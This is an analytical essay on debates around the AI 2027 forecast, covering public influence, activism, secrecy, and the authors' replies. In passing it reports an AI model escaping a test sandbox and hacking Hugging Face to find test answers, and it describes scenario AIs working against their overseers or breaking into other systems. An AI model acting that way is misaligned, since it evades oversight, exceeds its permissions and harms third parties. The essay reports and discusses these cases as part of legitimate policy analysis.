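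Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such figures measure how many people have used a tool, not how often or for what. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Far more doctors used AI for some purpose, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

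The figures of 76 and 12 percent are too far apart to measure the same behavior, and neither measures how often doctors let a chatbot overrule their judgment. Doctors still face malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports Alexander's claim that people will try AI without permission, but it doesn't show that they will hand important decisions over to it as quickly.

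### An explosion inside one company

Alexander's more important reply is that the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't need most of society to adopt AI. It depends on three groups: the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. An intelligence explosion requires only the companies. They are lightly regulated, they know better than anyone how to use AI, and little stops them from using a new model for research the day it is ready. Once a company has a superintelligence, he argues, the AI can help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

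Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their essay because it involves classified systems and needs separate treatment. This is a large gap in an argument about who controls powerful AI, since customers, juries and local officials have little say over classified work. Alexander pointed out that the Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, while the equivalent contracts in *AI 2027* aren't signed until late 2026.

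The two sides also disagree about whether an AI could become superhuman at most things without leaving the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that improved through practice. Within a few hours, AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of learning required more driving on real roads, and safety limited how quickly companies could expand it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable skills to be more like driving. To learn about medicine or economic policy, an AI would need to run experiments on people and organizations, and societies probably would not allow the number of these experiments to increase rapidly.

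Alexander answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more examples than a person does, and he sees no reason for that to remain true. ChatGPT also has a few hundred million conversations a day, so an AI that learned more efficiently might learn a great deal about people from data OpenAI already has.

This disagreement matters for the public's role. If AI has to learn from real-world use at every step, then hospitals, firms and voters can slow it down by refusing to take part. If it can learn from a little data, or from data that users have already handed over, these groups lose much of that influence. AI research is also one of the easier fields for a company to automate in private, because so many of its experiments are programs run on the company's own computers.

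### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in *Asterisk* magazine. It grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if companies developed and deployed it within ten years, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful. At the time, everyone involved thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later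 than their estimates when *AI 2027* came out.

The policy section of the Asterisk statement has more to do with the public. Both camps wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine AI systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also called for stronger whistleblower protections and legal safe harbors for outside researchers. They said current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making.

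They also agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They wrote that information about the latest capabilities, the rules companies try to instill in their models, and safety incidents "needs to flow quickly out of the companies and to the public". In *AI 2027*, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do, so this proposal would change one of the conditions that keep the scenario's public weak. But they wrote much less about what the public should be able to do with the information. An informed public would still need a regulator, a court or a legislature that could act on what it learned.

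### The position in November 2026

A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor were taking automated AI research more seriously. In their 2025 guide, they had written that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a nonprofit research organization, and made measuring progress toward self-improvement one of its four research directions. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want early warning if AI begins to automate AI research.

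They still don't think it has done so. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, which they plan to repeat as models improve, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These results are evidence that AI can't yet run a research program by itself, but a company could speed up its work a great deal with AIs that are good only at the checkable parts. In the early months of *AI 2027*, too, humans still direct the research and AI multiplies their pace.

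Kapoor and his co-authors also remain convinced that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They criticize people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, including many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. They also criticize people who want to keep professions and institutions as they are. Such people are good at using regulation, professional norms and "political pushback" to limit AI's impact, which can gain valuable time. But Kapoor and his colleagues think this can also block real improvements, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They treat public resistance as a force that shapes AI's effects, but they don't assume that the public is right.

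Kapoor and Narayanan's first priority for defense is societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected part of protection against AI. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so making one company's models safe would not be enough. They estimated in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that openly available models were only months behind the best ones. Trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would therefore delay their spread only briefly, and a single breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat the effort. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix security flaws, and screen orders for the synthetic biology materials needed to make a weapon.

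Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect this work because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many public and private bodies, few of which have any part in the decisions in *AI 2027*. In their view, American policymaking has accumulated so many veto points that unilateral executive action looks like the only way to get anything done. Their example is the Defense Production Act, which the President also uses in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* to shut down OpenBrain's competitors. On this point the scenario is close to their own account of how the American government acts under time pressure.

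### If AI automates its own research first

If a company automates most AI research before it deploys the resulting systems widely, the argument from slow diffusion has little bearing on the intelligence explosion itself. The explosion in *AI 2027* would happen at the same speed even if every hospital, court and school in America refused to use AI.

People would still test a system before trusting it, but different people would do the testing. OpenBrain's safety researchers do catch Agent-4 working against them, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the ten members of the Oversight Committee control this check, and they are afraid of losing a race with China.

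The distinction between capability and power holds up better. Even in the race ending, the AI needs senior officials to accept its advice and governments to approve its factories. It gets past these obstacles because it is extremely persuasive and because one government can clear many of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not become meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, the AI would face much more difficulty in the months after the explosion than the scenario suggests, and an angry Congress would have more time to act. Otherwise, elected representatives could give away the public's power without realizing it.

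They could also still be right about the economy. Even in *AI 2027*, unemployment has barely risen by the time the committee votes. Companies could have a superintelligence in their data centers while most people's working lives changed slowly.

But an AI might also take power without anyone's permission. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same would be true of a misaligned AI that broke into other companies' computers. Customers and juries could not block its deployment, because nobody would have chosen to deploy it. Better security at hospitals and power companies could still limit the damage if someone had paid for it beforehand.

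The public would therefore have to use most of its influence before the explosion, by requiring companies to report what they are doing with AI internally and by funding better defenses. In 2025, both camps asked for transparency, auditing and protection for outside safety research. When Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, they had still seen no concrete federal action on any of these requests.

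## The objection from activists and labor organizers

If people can influence AI mainly before an intelligence explosion begins, it matters whether they believed in 2025 and 2026 that they had any influence. Some critics think AGI forecasts weaken that belief. In their account, someone who reads that AGI is coming soon and that a few companies and two governments will decide what happens concludes that there is no point in joining a union drive or calling a legislator. Officials then feel less pressure, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

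People who reject this fatalism disagree about AGI. Some doubt that it is near and think companies use the claim that it is to shut down debate. Others think superintelligence could kill everyone and want a mass movement to stop it.

### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the power of technology companies, made the skeptical case in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The report calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over all others. For example, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. The institute objects that this argument hides the political work that solving the problem would require.

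Companies can also use the promise of AGI to justify demands that would reduce the public's influence. According to the AI Now Institute, Google began its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with AI's potential to "revolutionize healthcare," then asked the federal government to override state AI laws. This would reduce public influence because state legislatures are among the easier lawmaking bodies for ordinary people to reach.

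The institute also says that AGI talk makes refusal seem pointless, because if one company doesn't build it, another will. This gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. Stories about AGI and jobs treat workers as "subjects—or worse, collateral damage", when they could be participants with expert knowledge of their own work. The people it cites as having refused this role include nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who have fought facial recognition in classrooms.

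*Artificial Power* calls worker organizing "the clearest path" to protection, because labor campaigns have shown that workers can determine how their employers use AI. The AI Now Institute hopes unions will also try to change the direction of the whole industry. The institute is not a union, so its view of AGI forecasts doesn't necessarily represent organized labor's.

Its chapter on AGI doesn't mention *AI 2027*, but some of the criticism applies to the scenario, in which displaced workers never bargain over how companies use AI. But the chapter is mostly about companies that promote the promise of AGI, whereas the scenario comes from a nonprofit that mainly warns about its dangers.

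The AI Now Institute thinks this difference matters less than it seems. It says people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry by making AI look all-powerful and encouraging the idea of an arms race with China. It compares this to the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. This is a causal claim, but the chapter doesn't measure whether warnings have increased investment or use.

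Its evidence against AGI is also dated. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. But a promise can close off debate whether or not it comes true. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an AI program driven partly by fear of Japan, and the program failed to meet its own goals. If AGI arrives soon, the institute will have been wrong about the technology, but it could still be right that talk of AGI weakened opposition to the companies building it.

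### Accepting the danger and organizing against it

PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, accepts that AI could be catastrophic and wants an international pause on developing the most advanced systems. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), PauseAI argues that politicians lack an organized group of voters who will support them if they act on this issue and punish them if they don't. It believes it can build one quickly enough "in a wide range of plausible timelines". By the time it published the paper, PauseAI had spent about $600,000 and had thousands of supporters and an organized presence in more than 15 countries.

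On a campaign page about jobs, PauseAI says that the "labs will not slow down on their own" and that public pressure is what changes this. It asks people to describe how AI is affecting their work, but says it wants to keep humans in charge of the future rather than save any one job.

In February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest yet specifically about AI. They demanded that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step toward binding international rules. The marchers largely agreed with *AI 2027* about who makes the decisions, but differed in thinking that people outside the companies could change those decisions.

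ControlAI, a British nonprofit, focuses on legislators and wants a law prohibiting the development of superintelligence. Its website has a tool for writing to members of Parliament and a sign-up for local chapters. It says that extinction is possible but that "humanity can choose a different future". According to its 2025 impact report, ControlAI briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year, and over 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat. By July 2026, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign there (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*).

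PauseAI and ControlAI direct these arguments at companies and governments, so applying them to scenario writers is an extrapolation. Both groups could find *AI 2027* useful because it vividly depicts the danger they want to prevent. They would have more reason to object to any suggestion that superintelligence is coming whatever the public does. Axios summarized the message of *AI 2040* in roughly those terms, saying that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A campaign for prohibition depends on people believing that they can do more than delay superintelligence.

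The AI Now Institute and PauseAI would also organize people around different issues. The institute wants campaigns about wages, prices, data centers and surveillance at work, and believes talk of extinction helps the industry. PauseAI considers the risk of extinction the main reason to organize. Tech Policy Press's *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* calls for an "unlikely coalition" against leaders racing toward AGI with little accountability. Members of such a coalition could agree on some laws without agreeing about AGI, but they would still have to choose priorities. A union contract that limits AI in hospitals would not slow an intelligence explosion inside one company. But if that explosion is decades away, a movement devoted to stopping it may neglect harms that people could reduce now.

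### A forecast its writers hope is wrong

*AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and is "not a recommendation or exhortation". It invites readers to "debate and counter" the scenario, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned. A footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The footnote denies that *AI 2027* does this and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

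This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the forecasters want a passive public, but it doesn't settle whether they have helped to produce one, because a sincere warning can still discourage people. The warning could also have the opposite effect. If the race ending alarmed enough readers and they organized to prevent it, the forecast would be wrong because people had read it, and the forecasters would be pleased.

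Gyges, a critic of the scenario, replied that readers broadly took it as a recommendation anyway, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. As evidence, Gyges cited an interview with Vice President Vance, who had read the scenario. One official's reaction can't show how millions of readers responded, but if Gyges is right, the scenario may have reinforced the race its writers fear. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) also examines how stories about AI risk constrain government decisions. Such stories could make officials less willing to slow AI development even if they also made citizens more active.

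The AI Futures Project did publish advice for readers, *What you can do about AI 2027*. It warns that there may be only two years left before "humanity's fate is sealed", and says a world with an informed public would be safer. In that world, companies would publish detailed arguments that their systems won't cause a catastrophe, and the public would help scrutinize them. But most of the advice is about careers in policy, technical research, journalism and information security. It suggests that everyone else join public discussions, talk to friends and family, or donate. It mentions organized public advocacy in only one sentence, saying it "may also play an important role".

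A PauseAI volunteer replied in the comments that the list should include activism. The volunteer had lobbied state and federal officials, run a local chapter and held a protest while keeping an unrelated job. The office of the volunteer's representative had said that repeated calls and emails made it more aware of AI risk. Another reader on the AI Futures Project blog warned that recent activism had been at least as likely to do harm as good. The volunteer answered that people worried about AI had been so cautious that it was counterproductive. This was one person's opinion, but it criticizes the scenario's writers more directly than anything in PauseAI's campaign statements above.

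In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its top priority was being correct, its second was explaining its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience, and influencing particular powerful groups was "maybe third". An activist could still object that the project explains the danger to this audience but gives them very little to do about it.

*AI 2040* partly answers that complaint. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander urges readers to compare politicians' proposals with the plan and demand better if they fall short. He also admits that he had "kind of been in despair" for the past year or two, though he kept working on the problem. *AI 2027*, which he helped write, had disheartened him because, if it was right, even a competent government would struggle to respond in time.

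Mass organizing plays little part even in the hopeful sequel. A "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes the agreement with China that makes everything else possible. Later, the political will for large reforms comes mainly from AI forecasting tools that help voters, politicians and the media see which policies would work. Activists would probably expect that will to come from voters who had organized and made demands.

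### Whether readers act

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, is the clearest case of an organization using *AI 2027* to recruit. It launched a YouTube channel in 2025 with a video about the scenario, and said the channel would "inform, entertain, and energize" viewers and tell them what they could do about the risks. By March 2026 the video had passed 10 million views. 80,000 Hours then acknowledged that it could have made the next steps clearer in its early videos, and built a new page to guide viewers. A commenter asked it to add ways to help besides working in AI safety.

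The view count shows that a scenario can reach a very large audience, but the video's makers have said they lack good data on who watches it or whether it changes behavior. Some viewers may have joined a campaign or changed careers, and others may have decided that nothing could be done.

ControlAI has also found a large audience on YouTube. One paid collaboration with a popular creator received 1.6 million views, while the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ControlAI also has some evidence about what people do once they are interested. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that its British subscribers, about a quarter of a mailing list of more than 200,000, sent over 10,000 emails. These won an estimated five to ten additional parliamentary supporters, or roughly one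 for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

Those emails don't explain most of the support ControlAI has won in Parliament, where its staff also brief members directly. Ordinary people did change a few legislators' positions, unlike the protesters in *AI 2027*. But ControlAI's small professional staff may have done more of the persuading, so the campaign is better evidence that legislators will listen to warnings about superintelligence than that a mass movement is needed to make them listen.

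No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading an AGI scenario makes people more or less likely to act. The nearest evidence concerns jobs. Researchers in several countries gave people competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less likely to take part in political mobilization or support the more extreme petitions. People can therefore become more convinced that the government should act while becoming less inclined to act themselves. Even if a survey found that *AI 2027* had made readers more worried, we could not conclude that it had mobilized them.

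An experiment on scenarios would have to randomly assign people to read different texts. One group could read the race ending. Another could read a version with the same technology and dates in which voters or workers force a halt, and a third could read something unrelated to AI. A fourth could read the race ending followed by instructions for contacting a legislator, to test whether readers are discouraged by the story itself or by having nothing to do afterward. Researchers would ask participants how likely they thought AGI was and whether people like them could affect it. They would then record whether participants wrote to a legislator or attended a meeting that week, and again several months later.

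The groups would need to be large, because few people do either of these things. If 1 percent of those who read the unrelated text would write to a legislator, and a scenario raised this to 1.5 percent, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is a lot for a laboratory study but a tiny fraction of the audience for a video with 10 million views, so 80,000 Hours could test much of this by randomly varying what viewers see on its new page.

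## How the scenario authors answer

The *AI 2027* team has been answering critics since April 2025 in blog posts, comment threads, interviews and question sessions. They give three main reasons for the public's passivity in the scenario. They expect the intelligence explosion to take about a year, which leaves little time for politics. They expect companies to keep their most alarming capabilities secret, so most people would not know what there was to be angry about. And they think a concrete story has to take one path, because adding every plausible disruption would make it less likely and harder to follow.

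A critic needs different evidence against each reply. A bottleneck in AI research could refute the estimate of a year. A critic can check the claim of secrecy against what companies release and withhold. Tractability is a reason for choosing a method, and someone could accept it while believing that voters are very powerful.

### How long an explosion would take

The *AI 2027* team estimated that researchers would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence without AI's help, and about a year with it. Steve Newman called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which holds that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the total gain from speeding up the rest. If AI did 95 percent of that century of work instantly and the other 5 percent still went at a human pace, reaching superintelligence would take five years.

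The public would have more chances to vote in federal elections if an intelligence explosion took five years instead of one. The explosion in *AI 2027* mostly happens in 2027, which has no regular federal elections. Any five-year period includes at least one presidential election and two elections for Congress.

The team endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's answer to Newman. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than people do. He expected the copies to speed up mathematics more than a thousandfold, because they could do every kind of task it involves. Likewise, once AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, no part of AI research has to wait for a human. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still matter a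 great deal. But he guessed that the typical employee of an AI company uses computing power about a tenth as effectively as the best one, so a superhuman researcher might get far more from the same chips. The time the public would have therefore depends partly on how far skill can make up for a shortage of chips.

The team made a similar argument about economic obstacles. The technology writer Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data center by 15 to 17 percent. The team replied that the computation used to train the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, so the tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most. At that rate of growth, companies would make up a 17 percent loss in about six weeks. The team thought even a recession would probably take a constant percentage off an exponentially growing quantity.

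The speed reply works for political measures that make AI more expensive, such as a tax or a slower permit, but not for a moratorium, which would stop the growth itself. So it is a better answer to critics who expect the public to raise the industry's costs than to those who expect a ban. Whether a legislature or court could impose a ban within a year is a separate question.

### What stays inside the company

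Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought *AI 2027* underestimated how upset people would be about AIs that can hack on their own. The scenario's team answered that AI's scariest capabilities would stay secret, which is one reason they expected little change in Gallup's polling on the country's most important problem.

In his critique of the scenario, Max Harms, another reader, predicted that companies would release models as capable as Agent-3 and that the public would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models. If he is right, releasing such models would not be enough to make the public active. The *AI 2027* team's brief response didn't address his point about releases, but it did answer his prediction that AI companies would be more popular than OpenBrain. The team said OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would probably fall further as people lost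 their jobs.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, leading American AI companies in 2026 were withholding their most advanced systems from the public because they feared misuse, though nothing obliged them to. In the scenario, OpenBrain similarly keeps Agent-2 for itself.

But people outside the companies knew that some of these models existed, and the government reacted. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the White House's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier, and that the response to Mythos had included actual slowdowns. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the public doesn't hear of Agent-4 until a whistleblower leaks a memo about it.

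News of dangerous behavior also came out sooner than in the scenario. In 2026, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for the answers to its test. A break-in at another company is harder to keep secret than a memo. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded that July, Kokotajlo called the incident a more egregious example of misalignment than he had expected by then, and noted that nothing so serious happens in 2026 in his scenario.

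The secrecy reply was therefore right that companies would withhold their strongest models, but too pessimistic about what outsiders would learn. Still, outsiders can hear about one incident without knowing what a company's best internal model can do or how much it is speeding up research, so the public could know that something had gone wrong in 2026 and still miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

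### Paying for a year of secrecy

Anton Leicht's argument directly challenges the secrecy reply, because it suggests that a company can't stay out of public view for long. He calls AI progress "homeostatic", meaning that it tends to restrain itself, much as the body regulates its temperature. He expects progress to slow as AI becomes more important, because nimble startups turn into corporate service providers, computing power that serves customers isn't available for research, and society pushes back.

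The *AI 2027* team agreed with Leicht's prediction of how they would respond. In their scenario, most of the development happens out of public view, before AI has spread much further through society. Customers would use little of the computing power, and the public would have less to oppose.

Leicht had already answered this. Technology companies are betting on AI by investing in it, and governments are betting on it by giving it regulatory support. Progress toward superintelligence requires both to keep raising their bets, so companies have to keep producing stronger evidence that the bets will succeed. He argued that only fast, successful deployment could provide that evidence, because "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in markets and politics too.

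The team replied that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for a year, and cited Safe Superintelligence, a startup valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. It added that development need not be completely secret. Companies would have more freedom to decide what to release.

Some investors will back a company with nothing to sell, as they have with Safe Superintelligence, but this doesn't show that they would finance an intelligence explosion the same way. A company's valuation can be much higher than the amount investors have put into it, and the sums involved are growing. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, the data centers under construction in 2028 in the *AI 2040* scenario cost twice as much as the US military budget.

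The team's reply was also mostly about investors, whereas Leicht had included governments. *AI 2027* does address governments, since OpenBrain wins over officials by privately demonstrating Agent-2's hacking. But those officials still have to defend the company to voters who haven't seen the demonstration, and in the scenario they ignore the voters.

The leading companies had customers in 2026, so they did not have to rely on demonstrations. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the rate of the previous three years, it would reach $10 trillion in two more years. He expects growth to slow well before then. He also said OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled each year for about ten years.

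This supports Leicht's claim that deployment matters for funding, but not his expectation that it would slow progress. Sales can pay for more research. Companies also avoided choosing between secrecy and deployment by selling some models while withholding stronger ones. OpenBrain does the same when it releases Agent-3-mini. The team's claim that closed demonstrations could fund a whole year remains untested, though a company with enough revenue from older models might not need such demonstrations.

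Kokotajlo now wants the law to enforce one of Leicht's restraints. He has suggested limiting how much computing power companies may use for research, for instance by requiring them to use 80 percent of it to serve customers. Such a rule would be unnecessary if customers were certain to use most of the computing power anyway. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last", but that they were doing the opposite.

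### Three shocks at 30 percent

The tractability reply responds to *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by the writer Yitzi. In Yitzi's scenario, a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest together delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The *AI 2027* team would leave out each of these shocks because each, at an assumed probability of 30 percent, is less likely than not.

Each shock then has a 70 percent chance of not happening. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 66 percent. A forecaster who uses this rule will therefore usually leave out something important.

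The method is still defensible as a way to find the most likely path. The path with no shocks has a 34 percent chance, more than twice that of any other combination. The chance of unrest without a crash or a war is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15 percent, and each of the other shocks is equally likely to occur alone. But the most likely number of shocks is one, at 44 percent, because there are three ways to have exactly one.

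These figures change if the shocks are related. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, would probably cause a market crash, and a crash could cause unrest. Suppose the next few years are equally likely to be turbulent or calm, and each shock has a 50 percent chance if they are turbulent and a 10 percent chance if they are calm. The overall chance of each shock is still 30 percent.

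| Number of shocks | If independent | With turbulent or calm years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 43% |
| One | 44% | 31% |
| Two | 19% | 20% |
| Three | 3% | 6% |

The chance of at least one shock falls from 66 to 57 percent because the shocks now tend to happen together. For the same reason, Yitzi's scenario, in which all three happen, becomes more than twice as likely. The chance of at least one shock would be 30 percent if all three always happened together and 90 percent if no two could ever happen together.

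A story with no shocks is more likely than not only if the shocks are quite strongly correlated. For example, if half of years were turbulent and each of the three shocks had a 60 percent chance in those years and no chance in others, the chance of at least one would be 47 percent. But more than three things could go wrong, and the team ended its own list with "etc." With five independent shocks at 30 percent each, the chance of at least one is 83 percent.

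A story built this way has fewer shocks than its writers expect in the real world. If each of these three shocks has a 30 percent chance of happening, the average number is 0.9, even if they are correlated, but the story has none. It also leaves out how people would have responded to them. A stock market crash might turn investors against AI companies, and unrest might frighten Congress into acting.

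The team said that shocks like these partly explain why its median date for AGI was later than its most likely date. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2027 without any shocks, and that a crash would delay it by one year, unrest by two and a war by three, with the delays adding up. If the shocks are independent, 2027 is still the most likely year, at 34 percent, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 is only 49 percent, so the median is 2029. These delays are invented, and the result depends on them. If every shock caused a two-year delay, 2029 would be both the most likely year and the median, and a story about the most likely year would have to include a shock.

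Readers remember a scenario's smooth story better than the probabilities around it. In a later comment thread on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader said Kokotajlo had told everyone there were only one or two years left. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and said his own median had been 2028 and Lifland's, as he recalled, 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that the date 2027 had, for better or worse, become Kokotajlo's claim to fame.

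The rule's result also depends heavily on the estimated chance of unrest. The team used 30 percent, but someone who estimated 55 percent would have to include unrest under the same rule. Farrell and Shalizi's view of conflict gives some reason to choose a higher number than the team did. The team offered its figures only as an illustration and did not say how it would estimate them.

Mowshowitz defended the method more broadly on thezvi. He argued that a story has to choose one path out of many, and that telling no stories would be far worse. But he was defending *AI 2040* against the objection that it depended on too many unlikely events, and he pointed out that a scenario without any would be even less likely. This is also a reason to include a shock or two in a story like *AI 2027*.

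A scenario can also stay tractable with more than one path. *AI 2027* splits in two when the Oversight Committee votes, and *AI 2040* includes short versions of several policies that a president might choose. The writers could have added a branch in which, for example, public unrest leads Congress to halt training in the summer of 2027. They would have had to work out who had the authority to do this and whether the companies would obey. Another reader of the AI Futures Project blog complained that scenarios leave the answers to such questions implicit, and asked for "explicit modeling of coordination power", meaning who can act, when, and what they would have to give up.

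### The public's part in *AI 2040*

In a 2025 question session on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, a reader asked what it would take for the *AI 2027* team to call publicly for a pause. The reader said that most people they knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". The team promised a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and AI companies. A participant in the session also said that a peaceful mass movement or a general strike by AI company employees might conceivably prevent a catastrophe, but that working toward one was not necessarily the best strategy for any particular person.

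*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains the recommendations and gives the public a larger part, at least at first. Kokotajlo described its early years to 80,000 Hours. AI begins to affect the labor market and causes a "political wakeup", which makes it the number-one topic of the 2028 election. The next president and Congress can then choose from five plans: race to superintelligence; slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China; do the same while also sabotaging Chinese AI; make a verified deal with China, which the writers recommend; or shut everything down. Kokotajlo expects large portions of the public to campaign for a shutdown, and said that large portions are already very hostile to AI.

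*AI 2040* makes an important change to the timing of the election. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Americans elect a president seven months after superintelligence has arrived. In *AI 2040*, they vote while humans still do much of the work of AI research, and the winner makes the crucial decision in 2029. Voters have more influence mainly because the scenario gives them more time. It doesn't require them to be better organized than *AI 2027* did, so it is consistent with the speed reply.

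In the new scenario, ordinary people still struggle to get what they want through Congress. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and power becomes concentrated among the president and a few technology executives, according to SmarterX. The president in the main story also chooses a deal with China over the shutdown that many people want. The writers did not recommend a shutdown because they thought a shutdown agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for, but they have not dismissed the idea. In a comment thread, a member of the AI Futures Project called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A reply in the same thread said the project would be open to stricter limits on research if the political will appeared.

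*AI 2040* is a recommendation, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in it apart from the main recommendations is, by default, a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. When Rodriguez asked him whether the political awakening felt like a prediction, he said events could go that way but would probably move a bit faster. The election in the scenario is therefore better evidence of what he expects than readers might assume from a recommendation.

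If events move faster, voters could lose the advantage that *AI 2040* gives them. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, less than two months after the election. He therefore saw an almost even chance that companies would automate it before Americans voted.

*AI 2040* also tries to remove the secrecy that keeps the public weak in *AI 2027*. In 2025 the team used secrecy to explain why the public would not respond, but by 2026 it was treating secrecy as something governments could end. Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centers, while conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained AI) so that outside groups could check their work.

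The writers and some of their readers want this openness for different reasons. The AI Futures Project thread includes a warning that limiting what researchers may publish would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks and companies' safety arguments. The commenter who proposed the limits replied that the main reason to hope for an informed public was that it would start making "loud calls to stop the research". The project mainly wants the public to check whether companies and regulators are right, while the commenter wants it to put pressure on them.

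*AI 2040* depends on pressure from voters more than its writers acknowledge. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. But in a discussion on its blog, the AI Futures Project replied that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves significantly contrary to its incentives. An election dominated by AI could give an American president a reason to seek a deal. Without such pressure, the story depends on a president who chooses well for no particular reason. The writers put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 percent.

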